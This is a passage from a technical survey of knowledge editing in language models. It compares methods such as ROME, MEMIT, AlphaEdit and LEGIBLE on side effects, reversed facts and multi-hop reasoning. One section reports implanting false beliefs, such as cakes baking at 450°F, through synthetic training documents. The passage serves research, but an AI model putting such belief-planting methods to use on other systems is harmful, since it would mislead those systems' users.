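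Some cells also respond to more than one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top cell, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Each pair shares its last word, and the researchers recorded activity at the last token, so these cells may respond partly to the word. The shared word can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, and the same cell usually responds to an entity's aliases and translations.

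Suppressing Obama's cell impairs recall of many facts about Obama, and activating it can restore several of them. This matters for editing because a single intervention affects many facts at once. When a small part of a model can be used to control what it recalls, that part often represents a subject with many facts attached, rather than a single subject-relation-object triple.

### What one edit does to the subject's other facts

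CounterFact doesn't test the edited subject's other attributes. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) test them in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. For example, after editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, they give it the prompt "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The edit passes if the model assigns the true answer a higher probability than "New York". They tested 1,683 facts, each edited separately. PMET in the table is another method related to ROME.

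| Method | GPT-J, other attributes | GPT-J, neighbouring subjects | Llama-3-8B, other attributes | Llama-3-8B, neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 79.7% | 82.4% | 92.7% | 87.2% |
| ROME | 11.9% | 80.3% | 29.4% | 82.2% |
| MEMIT | 25.8% | 81.4% | 17.4% | 82.5% |
| PMET | 27.7% | 81.5% | 19.8% | 81.1% |

A single edit hardly affects the standard specificity score but sharply lowers the score for the subject's other attributes. The main problem is that the edited model often favors the new object even on unrelated questions about the subject. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the new object had an average probability of 48.4% on questions about other attributes, while the true answer's average probability fell from 8.8% to 3.3%.

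Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to "attention drift", in which the last token of the prompt attends too strongly to the edited subject. They ran the edited GPT-J with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. This lowered the new object's probability by 54% in one of their two tests and by 90% in the other, which states the edited fact and then asks about a neighbouring subject. Holmov and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation but did not measure the attention weights, so their evidence is less direct.

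They then added a penalty to ROME's search for the new value, applied to any attention head that attends to the subject more strongly than any head in the same layer did in the original model. The scores for other attributes rose to 27.8% in GPT-J and 47.7% in Llama-3-8B, still far below those of the unedited models. Scores on paraphrases fell by about three percentage points. Limiting attention can't fully fix the problem if the edited hidden state itself contains too much of the new object.

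In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found less damage with a different set of facts. Llama-3-8B scored 80.9% on other facts about the subject before editing, 53.0% after editing with ROME, and 65.6% after editing with AlphaEdit, whose protected directions come from a general sample of knowledge. They also sorted the tests by how closely the tested relation resembled the edited one. ROME did worst on the closest relations, but AlphaEdit did about equally well on the closest and the most distant, so similarity in meaning does not reliably predict which facts are at risk.

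The paper's own method, DiKE, tries to separate a subject's attributes before editing one of them. A small network is trained to split the subject's hidden state into two vectors, so that the model can recall the target fact from the first and the subject's other facts from the second. DiKE then changes the first vector and tries to keep the second constant. It scored 70.6%, which recovers about a third of the loss that AlphaEdit leaves. This is evidence that a subject's attributes are partly separable and that ordinary editors don't make full use of this separability. The remaining loss could come from real entanglement or from an imperfect split.

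*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* more directly lists the facts to protect. When an edit changes the US president, the list includes the country's capital, currency, language and continent. Zhang and colleagues added constraints of this kind to ROME and MEMIT. Both methods improved but still performed worse than DiKE.

Editing two facts about the same subject causes a related problem. In ROME and MEMIT, both edits have almost the same key, and a matrix can return only one value for each key. That value can in principle contain both new facts, as the original value contained many, but the second edit is not required to preserve the first. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the keys for two facts about one subject have a cosine similarity near 1, and that the first edit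 then succeeds much less often than when the subjects differ. CounterFact rarely exposes this problem because it averages 1.1 records per subject, compared with 4.9 in the paper's own benchmark.

The interference can be avoided. *EAMET* (2025) tested an editing method of that name by making 10,000 edits at once in three models. The method's success rate stayed stable for subjects with several edited facts, while other methods succeeded less often as the number of facts per subject rose.

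### Editing through the entity or the relation

If a triple were stored as one item, editing it through its subject should have the same effect as editing it through its relation. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of edit in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, testing every edit from both the subject side and the relation side. These are their results for ROME.

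| Model | Edit made through | Success on entity tests | Success on relation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Relation | 27.9% | 99.99% |
| GPT-2 XL | Entity | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-J | Relation | 31.0% | 100% |
| GPT-J | Entity | 99.99% | 91.4% |

Edits made through the entity mostly carried over to the relation tests, although success fell to about 75% when the researchers reworded those tests. Edits made through the relation barely carried over to the entity tests. With four other methods, relation edits to GPT-2 XL scored between 22% and 24% on the entity tests, about what the unedited model scores on CounterFact's efficacy test. If the entity tests are similar to CounterFact's, these edits had almost no effect when the model was tested through the entity.

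Wei and colleagues also ran causal tracing with noise added to the relation's words instead of the subject's. The hidden states that restored the answer were then in higher MLP layers and in middle and upper attention layers. Wei and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately. This agrees with the linear maps, which represent the subject as a hidden state and the relation as a matrix.

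However, the editing results could occur without separate storage. An edit takes effect when a prompt produces something close to its key. A key taken from the subject's name recurs in nearly every question about that subject, but a key taken from the relation's wording may not recur when that wording changes. Wei and colleagues also say little about how their entity and relation prompts differ, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the tests. Still, the results show that two edits meant to change the same triple can produce different models.

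### The reversal curse

A database that stores (France, capital, Paris) can answer both "What is the capital of France?" and "Which country has Paris as its capital?" A language model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023.

One possible explanation is that these models predict each word from the words before it. Suppose a model trains on the sentence "The capital of Veldria is Osk", about an invented country. The model has already processed "Veldria" when it predicts "Osk", so training strengthens the link from the country to the city. This sentence doesn't train the reverse link, because the model predicts "Veldria" before it reaches "Osk". In terms of keys and values, training makes the key for Veldria return Osk but doesn't change what the key for Osk returns.

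Such a model therefore learns a triple as at least two separate items. For the invented country, it lacks one of them. For France and Paris, it probably has both, because its training text mentions the two names in both orders. If an edit makes Lyon the capital of France, the model may still complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". This is consistent with Niu and colleagues' finding that edits to a country's capital carried over to the reversed question in only about a quarter of cases.

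Some of the asymmetry comes from the facts themselves. Many buildings are in Paris, so "What is in Paris?" has no single right answer, and failing to name a particular building doesn't necessarily show a gap in what the model learned. Tests of the reversal curse are most informative for relations that pair one subject with one object, such as countries and capitals.

### Diffusion models combine the relation with the subject

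A masked diffusion language model is trained to predict randomly hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides. Unlike in a left-to-right model, the subject's hidden state can therefore depend on words that come after it, including those that express the relation.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced recall in the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They hid both the subject and the object, then restored internal states to see which ones brought back the right object. In LLaDA, restoring the first attention layer together with the next eight MLP layers recovered 94% of the effect of showing the subject. The MLP layers alone recovered 78%, and the attention layer alone 24%.

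The researchers then restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in the first layer. The layer kept 84% of its effect when those tokens could attend only to the words of the relation, and 21% when they could attend only to one another. The relation's wording therefore enters the subject's hidden state before the MLP layers look up the fact. In GPT models the subject's key is the same whatever question follows, but here it depends on the subject, the relation and the relation's wording.

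A triple isn't a single item even in a model that reads in both directions, because when the object is visible and the subject is hidden, the same process takes place at the object, which has its own key. Guo and colleagues edited facts forward only, in both directions, and in both directions with many partly masked versions of the statement. The table gives accuracy on reversed questions.

| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
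|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Forward and reverse, many versions | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The forward edit did not change accuracy. It did have some effect in the reverse direction, raising the score by 8 to 14 points on another test, in which the models judge reversed statements. To explain the result, Guo and colleagues measured how much of an edit each question activates, which is the leak fraction p. In LLaDA, reversed questions activated 8% of a forward edit. Adding a reverse edit raised this to 56%. Questions about other subjects activated only 3%.

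Edits work less well on paraphrases when their keys include the relation. Edits fitted to the original wording of a statement succeeded on 54% of paraphrases in LLaDA and 72% in Dream, whereas ROME reaches more than 99% in GPT-J. Fitting the edits to versions of the statement with parts of the relation masked raised success to 68% in LLaDA and 99% in Dream.

The same keys should make it easier to change one of a subject's facts without disturbing the rest, because the tower's location and height no longer share a key. The CounterFact neighbourhood prompts that Guo and colleagues used can't confirm this, since they are about other subjects. Another of their experiments supports it indirectly. They used the subject's hidden state to search a collection with four facts about each entity. When they removed the relation's contribution from the first attention layer, the search still found the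 right entity every time, but chose among its facts no better than chance.

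## Whether conclusions change when a fact they depend on is edited

If a model held one copy of each fact and used it for every purpose, editing a fact would also change the conclusions that depend on it. This happens in a database such as Wikidata. If someone changes the Eiffel Tower's city to Rome, a query for the country of the tower's city returns Italy, because the query looks up the city first and then the country. A language model might chain the two facts in the same way. But it has probably also learned "The Eiffel Tower is in France" directly from its training text, and editing the city may leave that unchanged. So when a conclusion stays the same after an edit, the model may never have derived it from the edited fact, or may derive it in a way that the edit didn't affect.

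### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a dataset called RippleEdits to test whether editing one fact also changes the facts that depend on it. One example edits a model to give the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also say that Prince is Carminowe's sibling. It should take Carminowe into account when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings, or about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should also list Carminowe as a sibling when Prince is called Prince Roger Nelson. Two more tests check that the edit leaves other facts unchanged, so Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling and his mother should still be the same person.

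The dataset has 4,000 edits. Half are facts that had recently entered Wikidata, and the rest are false facts about randomly chosen or popular entities. The researchers scored only edits that worked on the direct question, and only tests that relied on facts the model already knew. Even with these filters, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. These averages include tests of facts that should stay the same, so they don't measure consequences alone. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 38% on questions that pass through the new object and 27% on logical consequences such as the reversed sibling relation. Accuracy on questions that used an alias was at least 86.8% in every setting.

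In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA-7B, the model repeated the old answer in 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. If the model had simply stored each conclusion separately, it should mostly have repeated the old answers. More often, the edit disturbed the conclusion without producing the right one. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME on this model by 29 percentage points on average, so the model could often work out the consequences of a fact when the prompt included it.

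In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) concentrated on chains of two to four facts from Wikidata. They discarded any chain that included a fact GPT-J couldn't recall. One item changes the creator of the film WALL-E from Andrew Stanton to James Watt and moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is then which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. Before the edits, the answer was Emeryville, where Pixar is based. After them, it should be Beijing, because Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. An item counts as correct if the model correctly answers at least one of three wordings of the question. The table gives the results for GPT-J.

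| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chained questions | Chained questions, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The unedited model, the right comparison here, answered only 40.5% of the questions even though it could recall every fact in these chains.

The correct answer to a MQuAKE question is often the object of one of the edits, as "Beijing" is in the WALL-E item, so a model can answer correctly just by repeating what the edit taught it to output. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, found 1,852 such items among the 3,000 in the commonly used subset. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, counted 241 of 300 in a test set of two-hop questions,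 which chain two facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models answered 81% to 89% of such questions correctly. A high overall score on MQuAKE is therefore weak evidence that a model chains facts.

The flaw makes ROME's low score more puzzling, since over half the answers were words that the edits had just taught the model to give. But ROME attaches the new object to the subject's name, and when the edited fact comes second in a chain, the question doesn't mention that fact's subject. The WALL-E question, for example, doesn't contain the words "University of Glasgow". Shi found the same pattern with AlphaEdit, which also depends on the subject's name. After AlphaEdit edits, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 58% of two-hop questions when only the first fact had changed, and 9% when only the second had.

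### How a model chains two facts

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this one, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the unnamed link between the two facts. Biran and colleagues found that early layers identify the bridge entity from its description, much as they add attributes to a name, and that later layers retrieve the second fact only after this step.

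The order in which the model retrieves the facts matters because text passes through the layers once, and each layer has its own weights. Suppose the hidden state doesn't represent Lennon until layer 20, but the weights that supply Lennon's spouse are in layer 12. The model stores both facts but can't chain them, because layer 12 has already run. This failure is called "hopping too late."

Shi measured at which layers the bridge has to be available. Each question referred to a country by a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person. Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of the description with the same model's hidden state for the country's name in the sentence "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, making the replacement at one of layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the question named the country. Replacements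 at later layers helped less and less.

Later tokens keep using the bridge for some time after that. When Shi blocked their attention to it from layer 24 onwards, Qwen2.5-7B kept 99% of its correct answers. Blocking this attention from the early layers removed only 40% to 48% of correct answers across three models, fewer than expected if every answer depended on this step. In the remaining cases, the model may have used other words in the question or a direct association between the subject and the answer. Such an association would also help explain why a conclusion survives an edit.

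If the order of layers matters, an edit to the first fact should work best in an early layer and an edit to the second fact in a late one. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying ROME at different layers of GPT-J. The test used 240 two-hop questions with an edited first fact and 359 with an edited second fact. The last column is the two-hop accuracy divided by the share of edited facts the model could recall when asked in different words.

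| Edited fact | Layer | Edited fact recalled | Two-hop question correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 0.31 |
| First | 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 0.25 |
| First | 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 0.20 |
| First | 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 0.10 |
| Second | 5 | 79.7% | 3.9% | 0.05 |
| Second | 10 | 72.1% | 6.7% | 0.09 |
| Second | 15 | 52.6% | 8.9% | 0.17 |
| Second | 20 | 28.1% | 10.0% | 0.36 |

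The raw two-hop scores understate the effect of depth on the second fact, because late edits work badly even on the single fact. The ratio roughly corrects for this. As edits move to later layers, it rises steadily for the second fact and falls steadily for the first. Late edits probably suit the second fact because the question describes its subject without naming it. At layer 5, the model has hardly begun to turn "the tallest building in the world" into the Burj Khalifa, so the hidden state doesn't yet resemble the key that ROME took from the name.

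When a fact is edited, its position in future questions is unknown, so He and colleagues wrote the same fact into up to six layers at once. Accuracy rose to 39.8% on questions whose second fact had been edited, but it was 23.3% on those whose first fact had been edited, lower than when only layer 5 was edited. Specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, meaning that the edited model usually preferred the new object even on prompts the edit should not have affected. The new object is also the correct answer to questions whose second fact was edited, so some of the gain may come from the model giving that answer to nearly any question.

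### Editing the route

Zhao, He and colleagues still found a wide gap between recall and use in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (April 2026). After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 61.5% of MQuAKE's questions about single edited facts but only 12.5% of its chained questions. Some chains involve more than one edited fact, so imperfect recall would lower the chained score even if the model combined facts perfectly. But if every chained question needed two edited facts, and the model recalled each independently 61.5% of the time, it would still recall both for 38% of the questions.

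Zhao and colleagues argue that ROME edits the place where a fact is stored but not the route by which the model uses it. They compared how GPT-2 Large answers a question about the language associated with Crytek, a games company, with how it answers a two-hop question that starts from the game Crysis 2 and requires it to identify Crytek first. The two-hop question involved additional attention heads and MLP layers in the middle and later parts of the network. Across 100 such questions, the heads that mostly affected the bridge entity (Crytek in this example) tended to come earlier than those that mostly affected the final answer. An editor who studies only single-fact recall would miss many of these components.

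Their method, MCircKE, first looks for the route, or circuit. It uses two prompts that differ only in the subject, for instance one that asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country and one that asks the same about Lionel Messi. Each connection e between two components gets a score:

φ(e) ≈ (signal for Santos − signal for Messi) × average slope of the loss with respect to that signal

The average is over five steps between the two prompts. A connection scores highly if its signal differs between the prompts and the difference matters for the answer. MCircKE keeps the strongest connections, 10,000 of them in GPT-2 XL, and changes only the weight matrices they involve. It uses a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which adds to each of these matrices a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Once the matrices are chosen, MCircKE uses only the single edited fact.

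| Method on GPT-2 XL | Single facts | Chained questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% |
| LoRA throughout the model | 52.9% | 25.6% |
| CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% |
| MCircKE | 73.9% | 49.0% |

*CaKE* (2025) starts from a similar diagnosis but changes the training data, adding generated questions that use the new fact as one step in a chain of reasoning. MCircKE's lead over CaKE shrinks to three points on GPT-J (59.3% against 56.3%).

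The comparison with ordinary LoRA shows that restricting training to these matrices helps, but it is weaker evidence that the old routes were the problem. Before the edit, the model could already get from Santos to Portugal and from Portugal to its head of state. If the edit makes Santos a citizen of another country, it isn't clear why the route that carried "Portugal" would not carry the new country. Training the matrices on the route could just as well have changed the form in which the fact reaches it. The scores also come from MQuAKE, so many of the correct answers are probably edited objects, which the model can give without using a route.

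### Facts to say and facts to read

Shi (November 2026) argues that the model's reasoning is intact and that fine-tuning writes the fact in the wrong form. Training on "Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia" teaches a model to output the word "Latvia". To find the official language of Lipnitskaya's country, the later layers need a hidden state like the one the model has after reading "Latvia" in a text, which may differ from the state that makes it output the word. Asked for the official language, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered "Latvia", and the model trained with CaKE answered "Russian". Between 25% and 56% of the errors with these two methods were answers that gave the bridge entity itself (here, Latvia).

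To exclude answers that only repeat an edit, Shi used the 213 MQuAKE questions in which the edited fact comes first and an unedited fact follows. In the main test, Shi again overwrote a hidden state in the fine-tuned model, replacing only the state at the end of the description ("the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship") with the original model's state for the new country. With the questions phrased as sentences to complete, this raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 54%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. The unedited model scores 51% on the same questions with its original facts, so one correct hidden state was enough to bring the edited models to that level.

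This is good evidence that the later steps still work after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning seems to have damaged them somewhat, since the same replacement in the unedited model gave 68%. Shi's experiments leave out MCircKE, so there is no direct comparison between the two remedies.

Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_LM + w (L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h(d(s)) − e(o*)‖² / ‖e(o*)‖²

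L_keep = the average over other subjects s′ of ‖h(d(s′)) − h₀(d(s′))‖² / ‖h₀(d(s′))‖²

L_LM trains the model to produce the new fact as text. In L_read, d(s) is a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", h(d(s)) is the edited model's hidden state at the description's last token, and e(o*) is the original model's hidden state for "Latvia" in "This is about Latvia". L_read is zero when the two states match. L_keep holds the states for three other people at their original values, h₀. All the states come from one layer (24 in Qwen2.5-7B), because the model has finished using the bridge by then. The weight w is 3. The training text contains no two-hop questions.

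The table gives the results for the 213 questions. The last column shows how often the layer 24 hidden state at the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Two-hop questions correct | Bridge closer to the new entity |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 37% |
| CaKE | 27% | 38% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 71% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 100% |
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | – |

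CaKE's practice questions brought no improvement here, although *CaKE* reports an example, about the baseball player Eddie Mathews, in which the signal for the bridge entity is stronger than with AlphaEdit or MEMIT. That signal measures how strongly the hidden state promotes the entity's name as an output, and Shi argues that such a state may be of little use to the layers that look up the next fact. A further experiment supports this distinction. When Shi trained the bridge towards the vector that makes the model output the new entity's name, and kept everything else in LEGIBLE the same, accuracy was only 22% to 23% on three models.

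AlphaEdit's 53% is hard to reconcile with the idea that an editor must also change the route. AlphaEdit writes to early MLP layers at the subject's name and uses no chained questions, yet the model chains the edited facts about as well as the facts it already had. AlphaEdit fails on MQuAKE as a whole mostly because of edits to the second fact.

LEGIBLE's advantage doesn't depend on familiar wording. About three quarters of the 213 questions contain none of the descriptions used in training, and its accuracy on these was 69%. On questions about invented people, such as the city of the bridge where Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works, it reached 41%, compared with 11% for fine-tuning and 66% when the question named the bridge. However, the scoring is generous because it accepts an answer that appears anywhere in a short output. Stricter scoring, which rejects outputs that also name the bridge entity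 or the old answer, gives 50% for LEGIBLE, 15% for fine-tuning and 35% for the unedited model.

### How well unedited facts chain

The other figures should be read against the unedited model's 54%. If ordinary training stored each fact as a single unit that served every use, the model should be able to chain nearly any two facts it knows. Missing knowledge accounts for only part of the failures, since Shi reports that the three unedited models know 86% to 91% of the second facts in these chains. Fine-tuned facts, at 30%, fall well short of ordinary ones, but even an ordinary fact is often available for one question and not for another.

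The rate depends on which questions are counted. Qwen2.5-7B got 75% right on another set of 203 two-hop questions, chosen because it could answer both halves separately. Shi then used LEGIBLE to rewrite the first fact in each chain without changing its content. Accuracy rose to 89%, even though training had not included the second relations or the wording of the descriptions. Fine-tuning on the same true sentences lowered accuracy to 57%. Neither method taught the model anything new about the world, so they changed how well it could use a fact it already had in further steps.

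Shi concludes that models also store much of their own knowledge as answers to say. Part of the evidence is that when Qwen2.5-7B processes "The person who wrote [book] died in", the author's name almost never appears in the top ten words at the bridge. But Shi also argues that a hidden state can represent an entity without favouring its name as an output, so this test could miss a working bridge. Stronger evidence is that overwriting the bridge with the model's state for the author raised accuracy on such questions from 27% to 39%. The model still got most of them wrong, so the form of the bridge can't be the only obstacle.

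### Models that reason in writing

A model that writes out its steps can avoid much of this difficulty. Once it has written "She is a citizen of Latvia", it can read the country's name from the text. On MQuAKE, written steps more than doubled GPT-J's score after ROME edits, but only to half of the unedited model's score. Wu and colleagues put the new facts into the prompt instead of the weights and trained Qwen2.5-7B to write out which of them were relevant before answering. It answered 90.2% of MQuAKE's questions on average, even though some of the prompts included irrelevant facts. Here too, the model seems able to chain facts when the new fact is available as text.

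Models trained to reason at length before they answer pose another problem, because the old fact has more chances to resurface in a longer text. Ren and colleagues edited one fact at a time in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, then let it write freely and had another model judge the answers.

| Method | Edited fact | Consequences of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 4.4% |
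| ROME | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0% | 8.9% |
| Retrieval of the new fact as text | 85.0% | 41.9% |

In the examined cases, the edited model often produced the right next word, but its later reasoning returned to the outdated fact. Sometimes the output included a plausible but made-up explanation to fit the new answer, and sometimes it stopped addressing the question. One might expect this if the old fact remains in the model after an edit and a differently worded reasoning step can still retrieve it.

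The usual scoring method, teacher forcing, can hide such failures. The evaluator feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks whether it would have predicted each one, so the model never writes its own reasoning. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with free writing in Vision-R1, a reasoning model that takes images and text. One edit relabels a picture of the central library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the model scored close to 100%. When it wrote freely, it identified the library, wrote that the supplied fact contradicted the picture, and gave the original answer. For some editing methods, the share of answers that were both correct and based on the edit fell to 0%.

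Two failures contribute to these low scores. The first is that three editing methods, fine-tuning, LoRA and WISE, left the model unable to produce reasoning in the required format, so none of its outputs were valid. The second is explicit rejection of the new fact, which was easiest to see when the researchers put the fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. On questions with a new picture of the same subject, stating the fact in the prompt worked 57.2% of the time when the picture was compatible with the edit and 10.8% when it wasn't. The rejection therefore came from a conflict between the prompt and the picture, which is different from an old fact in the weights overriding a new one.

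Reasoning doesn't always undo an edit. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents per false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One set of documents described a world in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. When the researchers asked the model for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, its responses usually fitted the false fact. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, although the researchers had to break each story into many one-sentence edits to use that method. The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B on such documents, then told it to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. The extra reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice and still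 settled on 450°F.

The documents also described implications of each false fact, so the model may have learned some of the conclusions directly instead of deriving them. The method was less reliable for facts that contradict basic science. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

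## Unrelated answers that change when a fact is written

An edit can fail to update conclusions that depended on the old fact. It can also change answers that are logically unrelated to the new one. Cross-talk between keys is one reason to expect this, and the edited subject's other attributes are often affected first. But researchers have also found changes in answers about quite different subjects, and sometimes in how a model answers in general.

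When writing a fact into a model changes unrelated answers, the cause can be how the model stores facts or a crude method of writing them. If another method writes the same fact into the same model without changing those answers, the model's storage did not make the change unavoidable.

### Entities arranged in rings

Many facts belong to a regular structure. For example, the months follow one another in a circle, and their hidden states in large language models lie roughly on a circle. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to such a structure when an editing method changes one fact in it.

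They invented a world of 2,048 numbered entities and arranged all of them in a ring three times, each time in an independent random order. Each ring has eight relations, which lead from an entity to the one that is one, two, three or four steps away, clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers then trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through this world, written as an entity, a relation, the entity it leads to, another relation, and so on.

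The model learned more than a list of separate facts. It recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It did equally well on relations that the training text never stated on their own, which it had to infer from their opposites. It scored 79% to 94% on new combinations of two relations. When the researchers projected its hidden states onto a plane, the entities formed a ring in the right order.

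They then used ROME to give one entity a false neighbour. This contradicts other facts in the same ring but has no bearing on the other two rings. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for one of those other rings, which the researchers had given to ROME as knowledge to preserve. The first column is the distance between the true neighbour and the false one.

| Steps | Recall | Inferred relations | Combinations | Distortion |
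|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −5.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | −66.9 | −71.2 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | −75.7 | −78.7 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | −75.7 | −78.9 | 27.3 |

The last column compares the distances between the entities' hidden states before and after the edit:

distortion = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

Here D lists the distance between every pair of entities in the original model, and D′ lists the same distances in the edited model. In the projections, the ring broke up as the distortion rose, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. They argue that to move one answer, an edit has to bend the surface on which the hidden states lie, and that moving the answer further damages more facts. Even when they used ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly, recall fell by about 22 points in all three rings, and the distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy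 loss between edits.

One edit can evidently ruin thousands of unrelated facts in a small model, but the shared geometry is less clearly the cause. After a three-step edit, the edited ring lost 77 points of recall and the other two lost 75 and 76, so the damage was not concentrated in the ring that contained the new fact. Four steps is also a very short distance around a ring of 2,048, and it's hard to see why moving an answer by two steps should need so much more bending than moving it by one.

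A simpler explanation is that the larger moves needed a larger correction vector, which could disturb other facts by more than their margins allow, with or without a ring. The distortion measure can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it also rises when an edit stretches the ring without breaking it. The one-step edits lowered recall by less than two points, so some nearly clean changes to these weights were possible. MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit showed the same relationship between distance and distortion, but they build on ROME and may share its faults.

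The researchers also tested a real model by editing the calendar in Llama 3 8B Instruct. For example, they changed its answer to "January is followed eight months later by the month of" from September to August, July or June, which are one, two or three months too early. For each distance, they used MEMIT to make 36 edits, covering every month and three intervals. The circle of months became more distorted as the distance grew. Some distortion was expected, since the edits rewrote the calendar. It is more telling that accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of general questions that require reasoning, also declined gradually with distance. The number of edits was the same each time, so it can't explain the decline, though the size of the corrections still might.

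### Which facts are most exposed

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, found far less damage to other subjects. They trained GPT-2-style models of 6, 12 and 24 layers on two artificial sets of facts, each with 200 entities and 50 relations. One set linked the entities evenly at random, while the other gave a few entities many links, which is closer to real knowledge. They then used ROME to replace the object of one fact and checked which other facts the model still got right.

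The models kept at least 99% of facts that had the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject, and only 17% to 57% of facts about the same subject. But in the 24-layer model trained on the hub data, the edit's average effect on the MLP output was not much larger for same-subject facts (5.9) than for same-relation facts (4.7), even though the model kept 17% of the same-subject facts and 99.8% of the same-relation facts. Averages can hide large differences between individual facts, but this looks like a case where a sizeable leak stays within the decoding margin for most facts and exceeds it for a few.

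Among facts about the same subject, those whose relation resembled the edited relation were more likely to change. So were facts whose output changed a lot when the subject's hidden state changed slightly. Takahashi and colleagues add that facts are more likely to change if their objects lie in a crowded region, but this difference was tiny in some of their six models and reversed in one.

In the hub data, edits to well-connected subjects caused the most damage overall. Correlations between a subject's number of links and the loss in accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. Much of this may be because a subject with more facts has more facts that an edit can damage.

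The contrast with the rings is the best support for shared geometry in either study. Both groups edited small transformers with ROME, but facts about other subjects collapsed with the rings and survived with the random links. A ring lets many facts depend on one arrangement, while random links have no regular pattern, so a model has to store them more or less one by one. The comparison is loose because the models also differed in depth and in the number of entities.

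### Capital cities edited together

Facts of the same form can interfere with each other when an editor writes many of them at once. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, used MEMIT to write 100 facts of the form "The capital of [Country] is [City]" into Llama-3-8B. The edits succeeded for 71% of the facts in French, 64% in Chinese, and 56% in an even mix of the two. For 100 assorted facts translated into the same two languages, the success rate was 86%. AlphaEdit also did worse on the capitals than on the assorted facts.

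These scores measure whether the edits succeeded, so they show interference among the edits but not changes to older, unrelated answers. The sets also differ in more than the repeated pattern. Capitals are among the best-known facts about any country, and they may be harder to change in a model than the assorted facts.

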